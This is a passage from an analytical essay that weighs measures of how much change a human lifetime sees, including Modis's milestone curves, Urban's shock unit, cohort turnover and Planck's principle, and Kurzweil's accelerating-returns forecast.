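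A bigger problem is that progress in one technology may be a poor guide to change in the rest of the world. According to a volume on slow growth from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, industries producing information technology made up only 2.5% of postwar US output but accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. If an industry of that size becomes 40% more productive every year, it adds only about one percentage point to the economy's annual growth. Computers can therefore improve a billionfold while output per hour across the economy grows by less than 2% a year.

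Nordmann gives an example of what goes wrong when people extrapolate from one number. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But Nordmann points out that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that the trend in speed gave no indication of whether this would get easier.

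### The complexity of society

In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon (not the economist) also warn against inferring a singularity from a single technology. They argue that economies direct resources to whichever industries seem to be holding everything else back, so a few industries grow extremely fast at any given time, but none stays the bottleneck forever. Their main example is computing, which they thought was already becoming a cheap commodity and would be less revolutionary from then on. That prediction looks doubtful now.

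They propose to look instead at the functional complexity of civilisation, roughly the range of things it can do. Nobody can measure this directly, so they infer it from two indicators. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They conclude that civilisation's complexity doubles every 15 to 25 years, or about once a generation.

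An 80-year life would then contain three to five doublings, enough for a 9-fold to 40-fold rise. The two Americans see the same change as a ratio, but the later one sees 5 to 16 times as much in absolute terms. Sharov and Gordon expect the doubling time to stay about the same, in which case complexity would grow exponentially without becoming infinite at any date.

Sharov and Gordon's indicators are weak. Publication and patent counts measure how much people write up and register, which may grow much faster than what a society can do, and patent counts also depend on the law. Their prediction of a stable doubling time also fits badly with their own estimates of the past, in which complexity doubled every 376 million years in genomes, about every 3 million years in the brains of our ancestors, and roughly every 800 years in written language. Each new way of storing and handling information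 brought a much shorter doubling time. They think this acceleration is over, partly because of shrinking populations, environmental problems and the threat of war, but it isn't obvious why another such step couldn't happen.

### A visitor who dies of shock

Urban measures change by its effect on an observer. His "Die Progress Unit" is the amount of progress that would make a visitor from the past die of shock. In his essay, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he imagines bringing someone from 1750 to 2015 and showing them cars, recorded music and a smartphone. He thinks the visitor might die. Someone brought from 1500 to 1750 would be impressed but would survive. To find someone who would die of shock in 1750, one would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming. The units get shorter over time. The one ending around 12,000 BC took more than 100,000 years, the next took about 12,000,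 and the latest took a couple of hundred.

Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a talk in which Urban used the unit, calls it "Tongue-in-cheek but not entirely". The unit does capture whether a later world would still make sense to someone from an earlier one, which measures of output and computing power miss. That test is close to Vinge's idea of a singularity as the point where old models stop working.

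Neither American lived through a whole unit, since 80 years is less than a third of the time from 1750 to 2015. The earlier one probably saw the larger share. Someone taken from 1885 to 1965 would meet cars, aeroplanes, television and nuclear weapons all at once, whereas someone taken from 1945 to 2025 would recognise much of the physical world and be amazed mainly by phones, computers and AI. Urban would probably disagree, because he thinks the world changed more from 1985 to 2015 than from 1955 to 1985. He argues that a teenager sent from 2015 back to 1985 would have no internet or mobile phone, a bigger shock than the one in the film *Back to the Future*. By the economist Gordon's growth rates, though, output per hour rose 1.9-fold from 1955 to 1985 and 1.6-fold from 1985 to 2015.

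How shocked a visitor is also depends on what they already know. In the Wharton talk, Urban chose Leonardo da Vinci as his traveller from 1500 and thought he would survive the trip to 1750. But Leonardo had drawn flying machines and would surely be harder to shock than most people of his time. Distance can have the same effect as time. There were still hunter-gatherers in 1750, and one who sailed to London could have felt much of the shock that Urban describes.

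The measure also saturates. A visitor from 1750 who would die of shock in 2015 would also die of shock in a far stranger 3015, so the measure gives the same result for both. Urban therefore needs a new visitor for each unit, and the visitors have different expectations. People who grow up with rapid change and science fiction may be very hard to shock, so the units could get longer even as technology sped up. The test covers only travellers who skip the years in between. People who live through those years get used to each change, which is why Americans born in 1885 could watch television in 1965 without dying of shock.

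Urban thought that if Kurzweil was right, the next unit might take only a couple of decades, and that people could find the world of 2030 as astonishing as his visitor from 1750 found the world of 2015. An 80-year life would then contain several units, although no earlier life had contained even one. A visitor from 2015 to the world of 2026 would find conversational AI startling, but would still know how to cross the road, buy groceries and use a phone.

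## The claim that one generation sees the most change

The measures discussed so far differ on which lifetime saw the most change, and each leaves a lot out. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks the baby boomers will have witnessed the most, tries to avoid this problem by measuring how closely history's major turning points are spaced. If he is right that the rate of change has peaked, the peak rate could be the upper limit that the lifetime bound needs.

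### From dates to amounts of change

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 13 lists of major events since the Big Bang, though he later also gives the number as 15. They include one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one that Modis drew up himself, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which fits the history of the universe into one year. Modis sorted the lists' 302 dates into time bins that get longer further back in time, choosing the bins so that each would catch one cluster of events. This gave him 28 milestones. The last three are modern physics, electricity, cars and aeroplanes (about 1900); nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (about 1950); and the Internet and the human genome (1995).

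To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis uses a definition:

importance = change × years until the next milestone

He reasons that a milestone is more important if it brings more change and if the next one takes longer to arrive. He treats all 28 milestones as equally important, because each is among the greatest events in history. The change a milestone brings is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it. If the constant is 1,000, the 1950 milestone brought 22 units of change, since the next one came 45 years later. (Modis's own units are a thousand times larger, which doesn't affect comparisons.) The change from the latest milestone can't be calculated yet, because nobody knows how long the gap after it will be.

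The total change a person sees in a lifetime depends heavily on the length of the gaps between milestones. If every gap were half as long, a person would live through twice as many milestones, and each would bring twice as much change.

Modis fits two curves to these amounts, plotting them against each milestone's number rather than its date. One is exponential, and the other is the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of logistic growth. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is less than half as long as the last. After the Internet milestone, the gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and even infinitely many of them would add up to only about 25 years. In calendar time, growth on this curve is therefore hyperbolic rather than exponential, and it reaches infinity in the early 2020s.

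The two curves give very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone after the Internet | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

(The 2002 paper puts the first logistic date at 2038, because Modis then counted the 38-year gap from 2000 instead of 1995.)

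Change peaked around 1990 on the logistic curve. Modis says this is the only time in the history of the universe when an 80-year life can include three milestones, and that the people who will see them are those born in the 1940s.

Modis prefers the logistic curve partly because it fits slightly better. If it were the true curve, chance alone would produce deviations as large as those in the data about 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the exponential. But both fits are acceptable, and Modis later called this a weak argument. He also appeals to common sense, because if the exponential curve were right, anyone still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever happen. Taken literally, that is absurd. But the absurdity comes from the curve reaching infinity, and any slowdown before the early 2020s would have prevented that, so the argument gives no reason to think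 the slowdown began in 1990.

### Kurzweil's use of the same data

Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data to argue for the opposite conclusion. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains several charts showing these milestones becoming more frequent towards the present, which Kurzweil treats as evidence of an approaching singularity. Modis, who had reviewed the book for a journal, replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). He called Kurzweil's approach a sort of pseudo-science. He agreed with Kurzweil about the past trend but argued that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve.

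In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential curve placed in 2009. In his 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counted three missing milestones. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he concluded that none of the five expected milestones had appeared. He wrote that there had been many small advances, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

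This is evidence against the steep curve, at least if one trusts Modis to judge what counts as a milestone. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's own forecast of 2045. Modis had said that the date from the exponential fit could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

### AI joins the list

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) starts again using only human history. He reduces 128 events to 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago and ending with AI, which he dates to 2023. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps this list, though he calls the method a heuristic rather than a precise measure. The next milestone should come around 2050 and might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

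A milestone in 2023 is ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 14 years later than the exponential one, so it is somewhat closer to the logistic forecast. But it contradicts the 2002 logistic curve, on which the 38-year gap after 1995 was the shortest there would ever be. The actual gap was 28 years. By Modis's formula, the Internet milestone therefore brought 36 units of change, a third more than the curve's all-time maximum of 27.

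Modis had put the peak around 1990. After fitting the curve again, he now puts it about 25 years after the peak in world population growth, which he dates to 1997. That places it around 2022.

None of the gaps between the 14 milestones is longer than the one before it. They shrink from 400,000 years, following the domestication of fire, to 46, 46 and 28 years at the end. The falling half of the bell curve therefore contains no data. The acceleration shows some sign of having weakened. Until 1949, each gap was on average about 40% as long as the previous one, and if that had continued, the last two gaps would have been about 19 and 8 years instead of 46 and 28. The dates are therefore evidence against ever-faster acceleration, but they are compatible with a rate that levels off and stays high. In that case, later generations would see about as much change as the luckiest boomers.

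The date of the new milestone is also debatable. Modis groups AI with big data and social media, and he says he dates milestones from when society began to feel a significant impact. Hundreds of millions of people were using social media by about 2010. If he had listed it separately at that date, the gap after the Internet would have been 15 years, close to the 13.4 that the exponential curve required, and one of the five missing milestones would have occurred almost when predicted. In his 2012 chapter, Modis mentions a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of it in a thousand years.

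### Why Modis expects a decline

Since the dates don't show a decline, the case for one has to come from theory. Modis starts with entropy, which is roughly disorder, and complexity, which is roughly how hard something is to describe. When someone pours cream into coffee, entropy rises until the two have mixed completely, while complexity rises and then falls. A layer of cream on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are not. He suggests that human society may now be near its point of greatest complexity.

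Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't show how far through the process society is. It also comes from closed systems, whereas human society receives energy from the Sun. Modis acknowledged in 2022 that the world his milestones describe is an open system. When he applied his curve to the whole universe in 2002, he concluded that the universe would end in about 15 billion years, but astronomers expect the smallest stars to shine for trillions of years.

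Population offers a more concrete mechanism. Modis notes that his complexity curve follows the growth of world population with a lag of 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He cites Robin Hanson's view that a declining population means declining innovation. He doesn't claim that the match proves anything, and it has a problem, because the population is still growing, though more slowly. If innovation depends on how many people there are, it should peak decades after 2022.

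The 2002 paper also contains some evidence for a plateau. Within the long rise, Modis found seven smaller S-shaped steps, in which the pace of change rose and then held roughly steady. The latest step, the scientific one, was 90% complete by about 1900, and he describes change in the twentieth century as fast but fairly constant. After each of the six earlier steps, the pace eventually rose again. Modis expects the next step to go down, but he infers this from the large curve, and the smaller steps provide no evidence for it.

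### Which birth years see the most

Modis's original claim doesn't quite fit his original dates. The milestones of 1950, 1995 and 2033 span 83 years, so nobody could witness all three in the 80-year life he assumes. Three years is a trivial error in a method this rough. The arrival of AI in 2023 removes the problem, but the new dates cause a bigger one.

The table applies Modis's formula to the dates in the 2026 paper and to the matching forecasts from 2025. The formula gives 21.7 units each for the milestones of 1903 and 1949, 35.7 for 1995, 36.3 for AI, 27.5 for 2050 and 16.2 for 2085. Modis doesn't publish totals for different birth years, so the totals here are the sums of the milestones in each 80-year life.

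| Born | Milestones witnessed | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1869–1903 | 1903, 1949 | 43 |
| 1904–1914 | 1949 | 22 |
| 1915–1942 | 1949, 1995 | 57 |
| 1943–1949 | 1949, 1995, 2023 | 94 |
| 1950–1969 | 1995, 2023 | 72 |
| 1970–1995 | 1995, 2023, 2050 | 100 |
| 1996–2004 | 2023, 2050 | 64 |
| 2005–2023 | 2023, 2050, 2085 | 80 |

People born from 1970 to 1995 would see the most change, and very few of them are boomers. They share the milestones of 1995 and 2023 with people born in the 1940s, so the comparison depends only on whether the 2050 milestone adds more change than the 1949 one. Modis forecasts that it will, which contradicts his claim about the boomers.

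The margin is only about 6%, and it shrinks to about 2% with the slightly different dates that Modis gets from all 128 events. That is far too small to show that people born in 1980 will see the most change, but it also means that these numbers are no basis for singling out the boomers.

Modis reaches a different result because he compares his curve with the span of a whole generation. He defines boomers as people born from 1934 to 1972, when US births were above their long-run trend, a much wider range than the usual 1946 to 1964. If they all live to 80, the generation lasts from 1934 to 2052, and this period "coincides squarely" with the peak. But that period is 118 years long, and no individual boomer lives through all of it. By the table's figures, only 10 of the 39 birth years in Modis's definition see three milestones. A boomer born in 1955 sees less change than a sibling born in 1945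 or a child born in 1980.

Some of these differences are artificial, since the method counts change only when a milestone arrives. It doesn't count nuclear energy or the transistor for someone born in 1950, although they grew up as both were spreading. Finding the 80-year life centred on the peak gives a smoother comparison. When Modis put the peak around 1990, that life began in 1950, in the middle of the baby boom. With the peak around 2022, it begins in 1982.

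### Equal importance and the choice of events

All these figures assume that the milestones are equally important. On the 2026 dates, this implies that the Internet brought 165 times as much change as the invention of agriculture, only because the next milestone came 4,620 years after agriculture and 28 years after the Internet. Modis defends the assumption as a simplification, arguing that the milestones should be broadly comparable because each one reshaped what followed.

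His conclusion depends on fairly small differences between recent milestones, so "broadly comparable" isn't enough. If the Internet and genome sequencing were about 40% less important than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, they brought no more change than those did, and the latest rise in the series disappears.

How events are grouped matters just as much. Electricity, the telephone, radio, cars and aeroplanes make up a single milestone, dated 1903 in the latest list. If Modis had split it in two, with electricity and cars in 1893 and aeroplanes and radio in 1913, a person who lived from 1885 to 1965, much like Nordmann's grandmother, would have seen three milestones worth 50, 28 and 22 units. Their total of 100 equals the highest in the table.

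Modis could reply that each half deserves less importance than the whole. His method makes a similar adjustment for lists that divide history more finely. But someone would still have to judge that electricity, cars, aeroplanes and radio together matter exactly as much as the Internet, and it is hard to see how the dates could show that.

Modis himself supplied the dates that mattered most in 2002, the milestones of 1950 and 1995. He used his own list because, of the other 12 lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format was too coarse to be much use there. On the exponential curve, the next milestone after 1950 would fall in about 1979. If Modis had included the personal computer at about that date, the last point would have fallen on the curve, and much of the evidence for a slowdown would have disappeared.

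Modis acknowledges many of these weaknesses. In the 2012 chapter, he says that Boyer's list came without dates, so he supplied them, and that another source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online. For the newer study, he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. But the scientists who contributed saw his list first and suggested only one or two additions each, so they were mostly reviewing his choices. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. This source doesn't seem very independent either, since a language model learns from what people have written about history, quite possibly including earlier lists like these.

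Richard Coren's list of 13 "critical transitions" provides another independent check. Modis fitted his logistic curve to it and found a peak around 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he allowed that it might be luck. The 130-year difference is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but it is longer than anyone has ever lived. If the peak was in 1860, people born around 1820 would have seen the most change.

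### Whether recent events only seem to crowd together

In an "Afterthought" to the 2012 chapter, Modis raises the more basic doubt that there may be no acceleration at all. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. He says this alone would explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. In papers from 2006 and 2007 about the apparent convergence of history, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had similarly suggested that people give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past.

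Suppose that major events have always happened at a steady rate, but that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many events from 100 to 200 years ago as from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. Modis's original milestones have roughly this spacing. Between the first cities and the milestone of 1950, each is on average a little more than twice as old as the next. His sorting method also encourages this pattern, because each bin holds one cluster of events and the bins are longer for older periods, so older milestones end up further apart.

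In the 2025 paper, Modis replies that people should remember a few supremely important events however much time passes. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for people to have forgotten anything so important. He also thinks recent milestones are unlikely to have gone unnoticed, since people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

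He is probably right that nobody has forgotten the steam engine, but people can remember events and still stop counting them separately. Someone making a list in 1930 might have given electricity, the car, the aeroplane and radio an entry each. From 2025, those four count as one milestone, while the Internet and AI count as two. A historian in 2200 may treat those two as a single event, the computer revolution.

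This explanation is as much a problem for Modis as for Kurzweil, because the crowding that Kurzweil extends into the future also forms the rising side of Modis's bell curve. If memory produces the crowding, the milestones aren't good evidence for a coming singularity, a peak, or a constant pace of change. The explanation also predicts that lists will tend to converge on a date close to when people compile them. This fits how Modis's peak moved from around 1990 in his first paper to around 2022 in his latest ones.

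### Panov and Korotayev's turning point

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a series of turning points, independently of Kurzweil, from the beginning of life on Earth to the information revolution. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbolic curve fits Panov's series almost perfectly and reaches infinity around 2027. For the series that Kurzweil took from Modis, the curve reaches infinity around 2029.

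Korotayev interprets the date as a turning point after which development will gradually slow down, and doesn't expect infinitely fast progress in either year. This fits the mathematics, since a formula in which the gaps between milestones shrink to zero has to fail at some point, but it could fail before either year. Korotayev notes that his curve closely resembles the one behind Heinz von Foerster's 1960 forecast of an infinite population. World population had stopped following that curve by the early 1970s, more than 50 years before the date von Foerster forecast.

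The close agreement between the series makes it less likely that one author's tastes produced the pattern. But it doesn't rule out the effect of memory, because Panov and Modis were looking back from almost the same moment in history.

*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also casts doubt on Modis's original assumption that a single law has governed complexity since the Big Bang. Korotayev distinguishes the growth of complexity in the universe, which slowed during the universe's first few billion years, from the growth on Earth, which has been speeding up. If these are separate processes, one curve running from the first atoms to the Internet has no clear meaning. Modis avoids this objection in his newer papers by starting with fire.

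Korotayev and Modis both expect the pace of change to peak and then slow, and their dates for the peak are within about five years of each other. If the pace peaks in 2027 and then falls as quickly as it rose, the 80-year life that includes the most change runs from 1987 to 2067. Even the youngest boomers by the usual definition, born in 1964, would reach 80 in 2044 and miss the last 23 years of that period.

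## Whether the succession of generations limits the speed of change

Neither physical limits nor lists of milestones give a useful maximum for the rate of change, so the best remaining candidate is cohort turnover. If people rarely change their minds, a society can change only as fast as older people die and younger people replace them, and no invention can speed this up.

### How cohort turnover works

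The demographer Norman Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, calls this process "demographic metabolism". The article first appeared in 1965, and the sociologist Ethan Fosse (2023) considers it arguably the most influential work on the subject. A birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or few years. Its members go through school at the same time, pick up ideas from one another, and live through the same events when young. If they revise their views only a little after that, each cohort keeps its own outlook for life. The balance of outlooks shifts as new cohorts enter and old ones die out, so the prevailing outlook in a society can change even if no individual's does.

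Suppose that everyone becomes an adult at 20 and dies at 80, that all cohorts are the same size, and that no adult yet holds some new view. From now on, everyone who turns 20 adopts it and nobody older ever does. Each year one-sixtieth of the adults die and as many young people replace them, so the share holding the new view rises by 1.7 percentage points. It reaches 25% after 15 years, 50% after 30 and 100% after 60, however good the arguments for the view are.

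Real cohorts are never unanimous, which slows the change. If 80% of newcomers hold a view, compared with 20% of the people they replace, the share of people who hold it rises by one percentage point a year and takes 30 years to get from 20% to 50%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that older people never change their minds. In the first example, if 3% of the remaining holdouts did so each year, the new view would have a majority after 14 years instead of 30.

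American attitudes to same-sex marriage show that adults revise their views even on a question that divided young and old. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, a gain of 43 points in 25 years. In the simple model, turnover could add at most 42 points in that time, and only if every newcomer was in favour and everyone who died was against. If about 80% of newcomers and 15% of those who died were in favour, turnover would explain about 27 points. The other 16 would have to come mostly from adults who changed their minds.

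Ryder thought new cohorts could threaten a society's stability but also gave it an opportunity to transform itself. He wasn't proposing a limit on the speed of change. *Cohort Change*, an encyclopedia article, similarly presents the replacement of cohorts as a chance for societies to rethink people's roles, rights and responsibilities. An argument that this replacement limits the speed of change also needs the premise that nothing else changes a society nearly as fast.

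Even if the turnover of generations limits how fast each new view spreads, it doesn't limit how much a society changes in one generation, because people entering adulthood can bring new views about religion, work, food and machines all at once. Those who turn 20 a decade later can bring different views again.

### Planck's remark and its test

Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents die and younger scientists grow up used to it, not because the opponents are persuaded. If he was right, new ideas can't take hold in science until their opponents die, however fast the ideas arrive.

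Researchers who tested this idea found little support for it, according to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). Established scientists don't seem to be much slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The three economists suggest that once such a theory exists, scientists have too much to lose by resisting or ignoring it. They expected leading figures to have more influence over ordinary research, where no new result is so obviously right that everyone has to accept it.

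Their own test relied on early deaths. They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for large grants, heavily cited papers, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

The economists then took each paper that one of these stars had published as last author in the final five years of their life. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm used titles, abstracts and keywords to find the papers closest in subject, ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. The economists counted each group of related papers as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. The subfields are narrow. For example, a 1998 paper from the laboratory of the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, has 72 related papers.

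A subfield might have grown or shrunk even if its star had lived. To allow for this, the economists built 31,142 comparison subfields around similar papers by leading scientists who were still alive. They then measured how publication in the two groups diverged after the star's death.

After the death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the papers that were later cited most, at about 38% for the top 1% by citations, and there was no increase in the bottom quarter. The effects grew over time, and five years after the death, the extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for the ones collaborators were no longer writing.

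So Planck was right that the death of a leading scientist can open up a field, but this doesn't show that the succession of generations limits how fast science advances. The total number of papers in the subfield rose by only about 5%, which could be chance. The scientists who moved in wrote about the dead scientist's subject instead of others, and didn't publish more overall. The deaths changed the direction of research more clearly than its pace. Science may have gained on balance, since the new papers were unusually influential, but nobody knows what the newcomers would have found in the fields they left.

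Most of the newcomers already had careers elsewhere in science, so they weren't a new generation either. In the subfields as a whole, scientists publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the papers whose authors the economists could match to a roster of medical faculty. Planck's explanation requires people who grew up with a new idea, but here working scientists changed topic, many of them within five years. They brought more recent ideas and often didn't build on the star's work, though they didn't generally overturn it.

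The age pattern also fits poorly with Planck's view. Most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, whereas generational turnover normally happens through people dying old. The deaths of older stars had a small and uncertain effect. Perhaps elderly scientists no longer deter many outsiders, in which case a field doesn't have to wait for them to die before it can change.

Very few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders away. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. After the death of a star with above-average citations, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13%, compared with less than 4% for the less cited stars. Where the star's collaborators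 sat on grant panels, papers by non-collaborators showed no clear growth even after the death, although that comparison rests on a fairly small sample.

The results might differ in other kinds of research. Where work depends on very expensive equipment, as in particle physics, insiders may find it easier to pass control to one another. In fields where people work alone, newcomers may face less resistance. In industry, a firm that ignores a better method may lose money, so it has a reason to adopt the method without waiting for anyone to retire.

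### Generations and long economic waves

Some forecasters think human generations set the rhythm of the whole economy. In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev described long waves of faster and slower growth, each lasting about 50 to 60 years. Devezas and Corredine (2001), in *The biological determinants of long-wave behavior in socioeconomic growth and development*, trace these waves to human biology. They treat each wave as a learning process, and claim that our biological clocks and capacity to learn constrain its timing. A wave covers about two generations, which on this view is roughly how long a society needs to master one set of technologies and prepare for the next. An 80-year life would contain about one and a half waves.

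The rhythm itself may not exist. *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* acknowledges that long waves have many supporters but that most mainstream economists reject them, partly because many have failed to find them in figures for economic growth. Each wave is said to last 50 to 60 years, so only about four fit between the Industrial Revolution and the present, which is very few for establishing a regular cycle. Devezas and Corredine also attribute the biological clocks to fixed cosmic cycles, which makes the theory even harder to accept on so little data.

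Even if the waves are real, their length limits only how often one set of technologies replaces another, not how much each replacement changes. Kurzweil's billionfold gain in computing per dollar, for example, took 40 years, less than one wave. Devezas and Corredine's theory could support the lifetime bound only if it set a maximum for the amount of change in a wave as well as a minimum for the wave's length.

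### The claim that change has already outrun generations

In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that important changes had once taken much longer than a human lifetime but now took considerably less. He estimated that mountains had needed about a million years to rise and climates about 5,000 years to shift, and that major inventions such as metalworking had come at least 500 years apart. When change was that slow, people could raise their children for the world they knew themselves. He thought that much of politics, economics and education still assumed that children would live as their parents had, and that his was "the first period of human history for which this assumption is false".

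Whitehead's history is rather uneven. He saw practically no technical advance between 100 and 1400 AD, although Europe gained windmills, spectacles and paper mills in those centuries. He also thought the principles of technology were remarkably uniform from 1830 to 1890, even though railways and the telegraph spread in that period. But he was surely right that, by the 1930s, parents could no longer expect their children to live as they had.

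The American writer Alvin Toffler made a similar point in *Future Shock* (1970). He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent roughly 650 of those lifetimes in caves, and large numbers of people had seen print only in the last six. Most of the goods in everyday use were developed in the 800th. This vividly shows how recent modern life is, but it has the same weakness as Price's figure for scientists, because under steady exponential growth the latest lifetime always looks exceptional.

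Toffler also believed that people can absorb only so much change in a short time. He called the stress and disorientation that result from exceeding this limit "future shock". Change must exceed the limit for future shock to occur, so the limit does not itself cap the rate of change. It would do so only if overwhelmed people managed to stop the changes, for example by voting against them or refusing to buy new products.

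Neither Whitehead nor Toffler quite refutes the idea that the turnover of generations sets the pace of change. In the numerical example, turnover spreads a new view from nobody to everybody in 60 years, which is also less than a lifetime. To spread faster than turnover would carry it, a change has to gain more than 1.7 percentage points of the population a year.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes a stronger claim in *Social Acceleration* (2005 in German, 2013 in English). He argues that social change took several generations in early modern times, later came with each new generation, and now happens within one. Work is one of his main examples. A son once took over his father's trade, later generations chose an occupation for life, and people now expect to change jobs repeatedly. If Rosa is right, adults have to keep revising how they live, contrary to the turnover argument's premise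 that they rarely do.

Some of the evidence fits this sequence badly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American worker had been with their current employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024, so the recent acceleration is hard to see in job tenure, at least.

The case is much clearer for consumer technology. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 77% in 2016. Generational turnover could have added about 9 of those 42 points, so most of the new owners must have been people who were already adults in 2011 but didn't have a smartphone.

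### Where turnover still matters

People could buy smartphones without giving up a deep conviction. Generational turnover matters more for questions of religion, morality or political loyalty, where changing sides can be painful and people can often hold out with little consequence. Whitehead thought that a widespread type of religious interest dominates for about a hundred years, whereas a fashion in dress lasts between three months and three years. Because these speeds differ so widely, it makes little sense to set a single limit on how fast a whole society can change.

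Some changes don't require people to agree. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government made the switch anyway in September 1967, and practically every driver changed sides on the same day. Cohort turnover could have replaced only a fifth of the adults in those 12 years. Wars, new weapons and financial crises can also transform people's lives whether or not they change their minds.

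Organisations can also turn over much faster than populations. A company that replaces 15% of its staff each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, will have mostly new people after a little more than four years. A start-up has no established staff to replace. The length of a generation determines the rate of turnover only in groups that people join when young and leave when they die, such as a national electorate, and even there migration can speed up turnover.

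A defender of the ceiling could answer that the slow parts of society hold back the fast ones. Voters and judges who formed their views 40 years ago can ban a technology that younger people would adopt at once. How much this slows change depends on how many people or countries have to agree. If every country had to approve a technology, the last to approve would delay it everywhere. If one country can go ahead alone, the others can keep the technology out of their own territory but may still have to live with its effects, as they would with a new weapon.

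Even where a society changes only through turnover, one person can live to see its opinion reverse completely, so turnover doesn't support the lifetime bound. In the numerical example, someone born when the new view began to spread would be 60 when the last opponent died, and would have another 20 years to live.

### Whether machine researchers would escape the limit

All of these mechanisms involve human minds. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that AI systems don't take 20 years to grow up, and that developers can retrain or replace them within months. If such systems did most of the research, progress in a field wouldn't depend on its leading scientists dying or on outsiders becoming willing to challenge them.

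This seems right about the production of ideas, but replacing AI systems quickly helps only if the new ones have different ideas or can test ideas well enough to correct what they learned. Planck's younger scientists mattered because they had grown up with different ideas from their elders. Developers train AI systems largely on what people have already written, so a new system may start with much the same ideas as the old one.

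Human turnover could still slow the use of whatever the machines discover. Suppose members of some profession work for 40 years and adopt new methods only during their training. Half of them would still use the old methods 20 years after a discovery, whether a human or a machine had made it. Much longer careers would lengthen this delay. How quickly people adopt AI and how much it speeds up research are separate empirical questions.

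But people adopt some discoveries faster than others. A surgeon can ignore a slightly better technique until retirement, but would find it much harder to ignore one that saved every patient. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists of all ages similarly accept scientific revolutions, because holding out puts them at too great a disadvantage. If this holds outside science, the succession of generations is least likely to delay the large changes that singularity forecasts are about. Those changes may well provoke fiercer opposition than small ones, but then the opponents' political power slows them, and that power can grow or collapse within a few years.

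## The reply that progress will accelerate within a lifetime

Most people who expect a singularity accept that lives are short, and many accept that the rate of change has a maximum. Their main reply to the lifetime bound is that this maximum is far above any rate people have experienced, and that the current rate is rising fast. If they are right, the next 80 years could bring much more change than the last 80, and the change that Nordmann's grandmother or Lindbergh witnessed is a poor guide to what a child born today will witness.

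Ray Kurzweil bases this reply on a historical trend. Other writers expect progress to accelerate because AI systems will do research, which could happen even if Kurzweil has misread history.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicts that people will witness about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate in 2000. He thinks the rate of progress doubles about every decade. In his view, other forecasters expect too little because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume that the next few decades will resemble the last few.

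If one unit is a year's progress at the 2000 rate, the rate in year t is r(t) = 2^((t − 2000)/10). A person born in year b who lives L years then witnesses

W = (10 / ln 2) × (2^((b + L − 2000)/10) − 2^((b − 2000)/10)).

| Period | Progress, in years at the 2000 rate |
|---|---|
| 1885–1965 | 1.3 |
| 1920–2000 | 14.4 |
| 1945–2025 | 81 |
| 2000–2080 | 3,680 |
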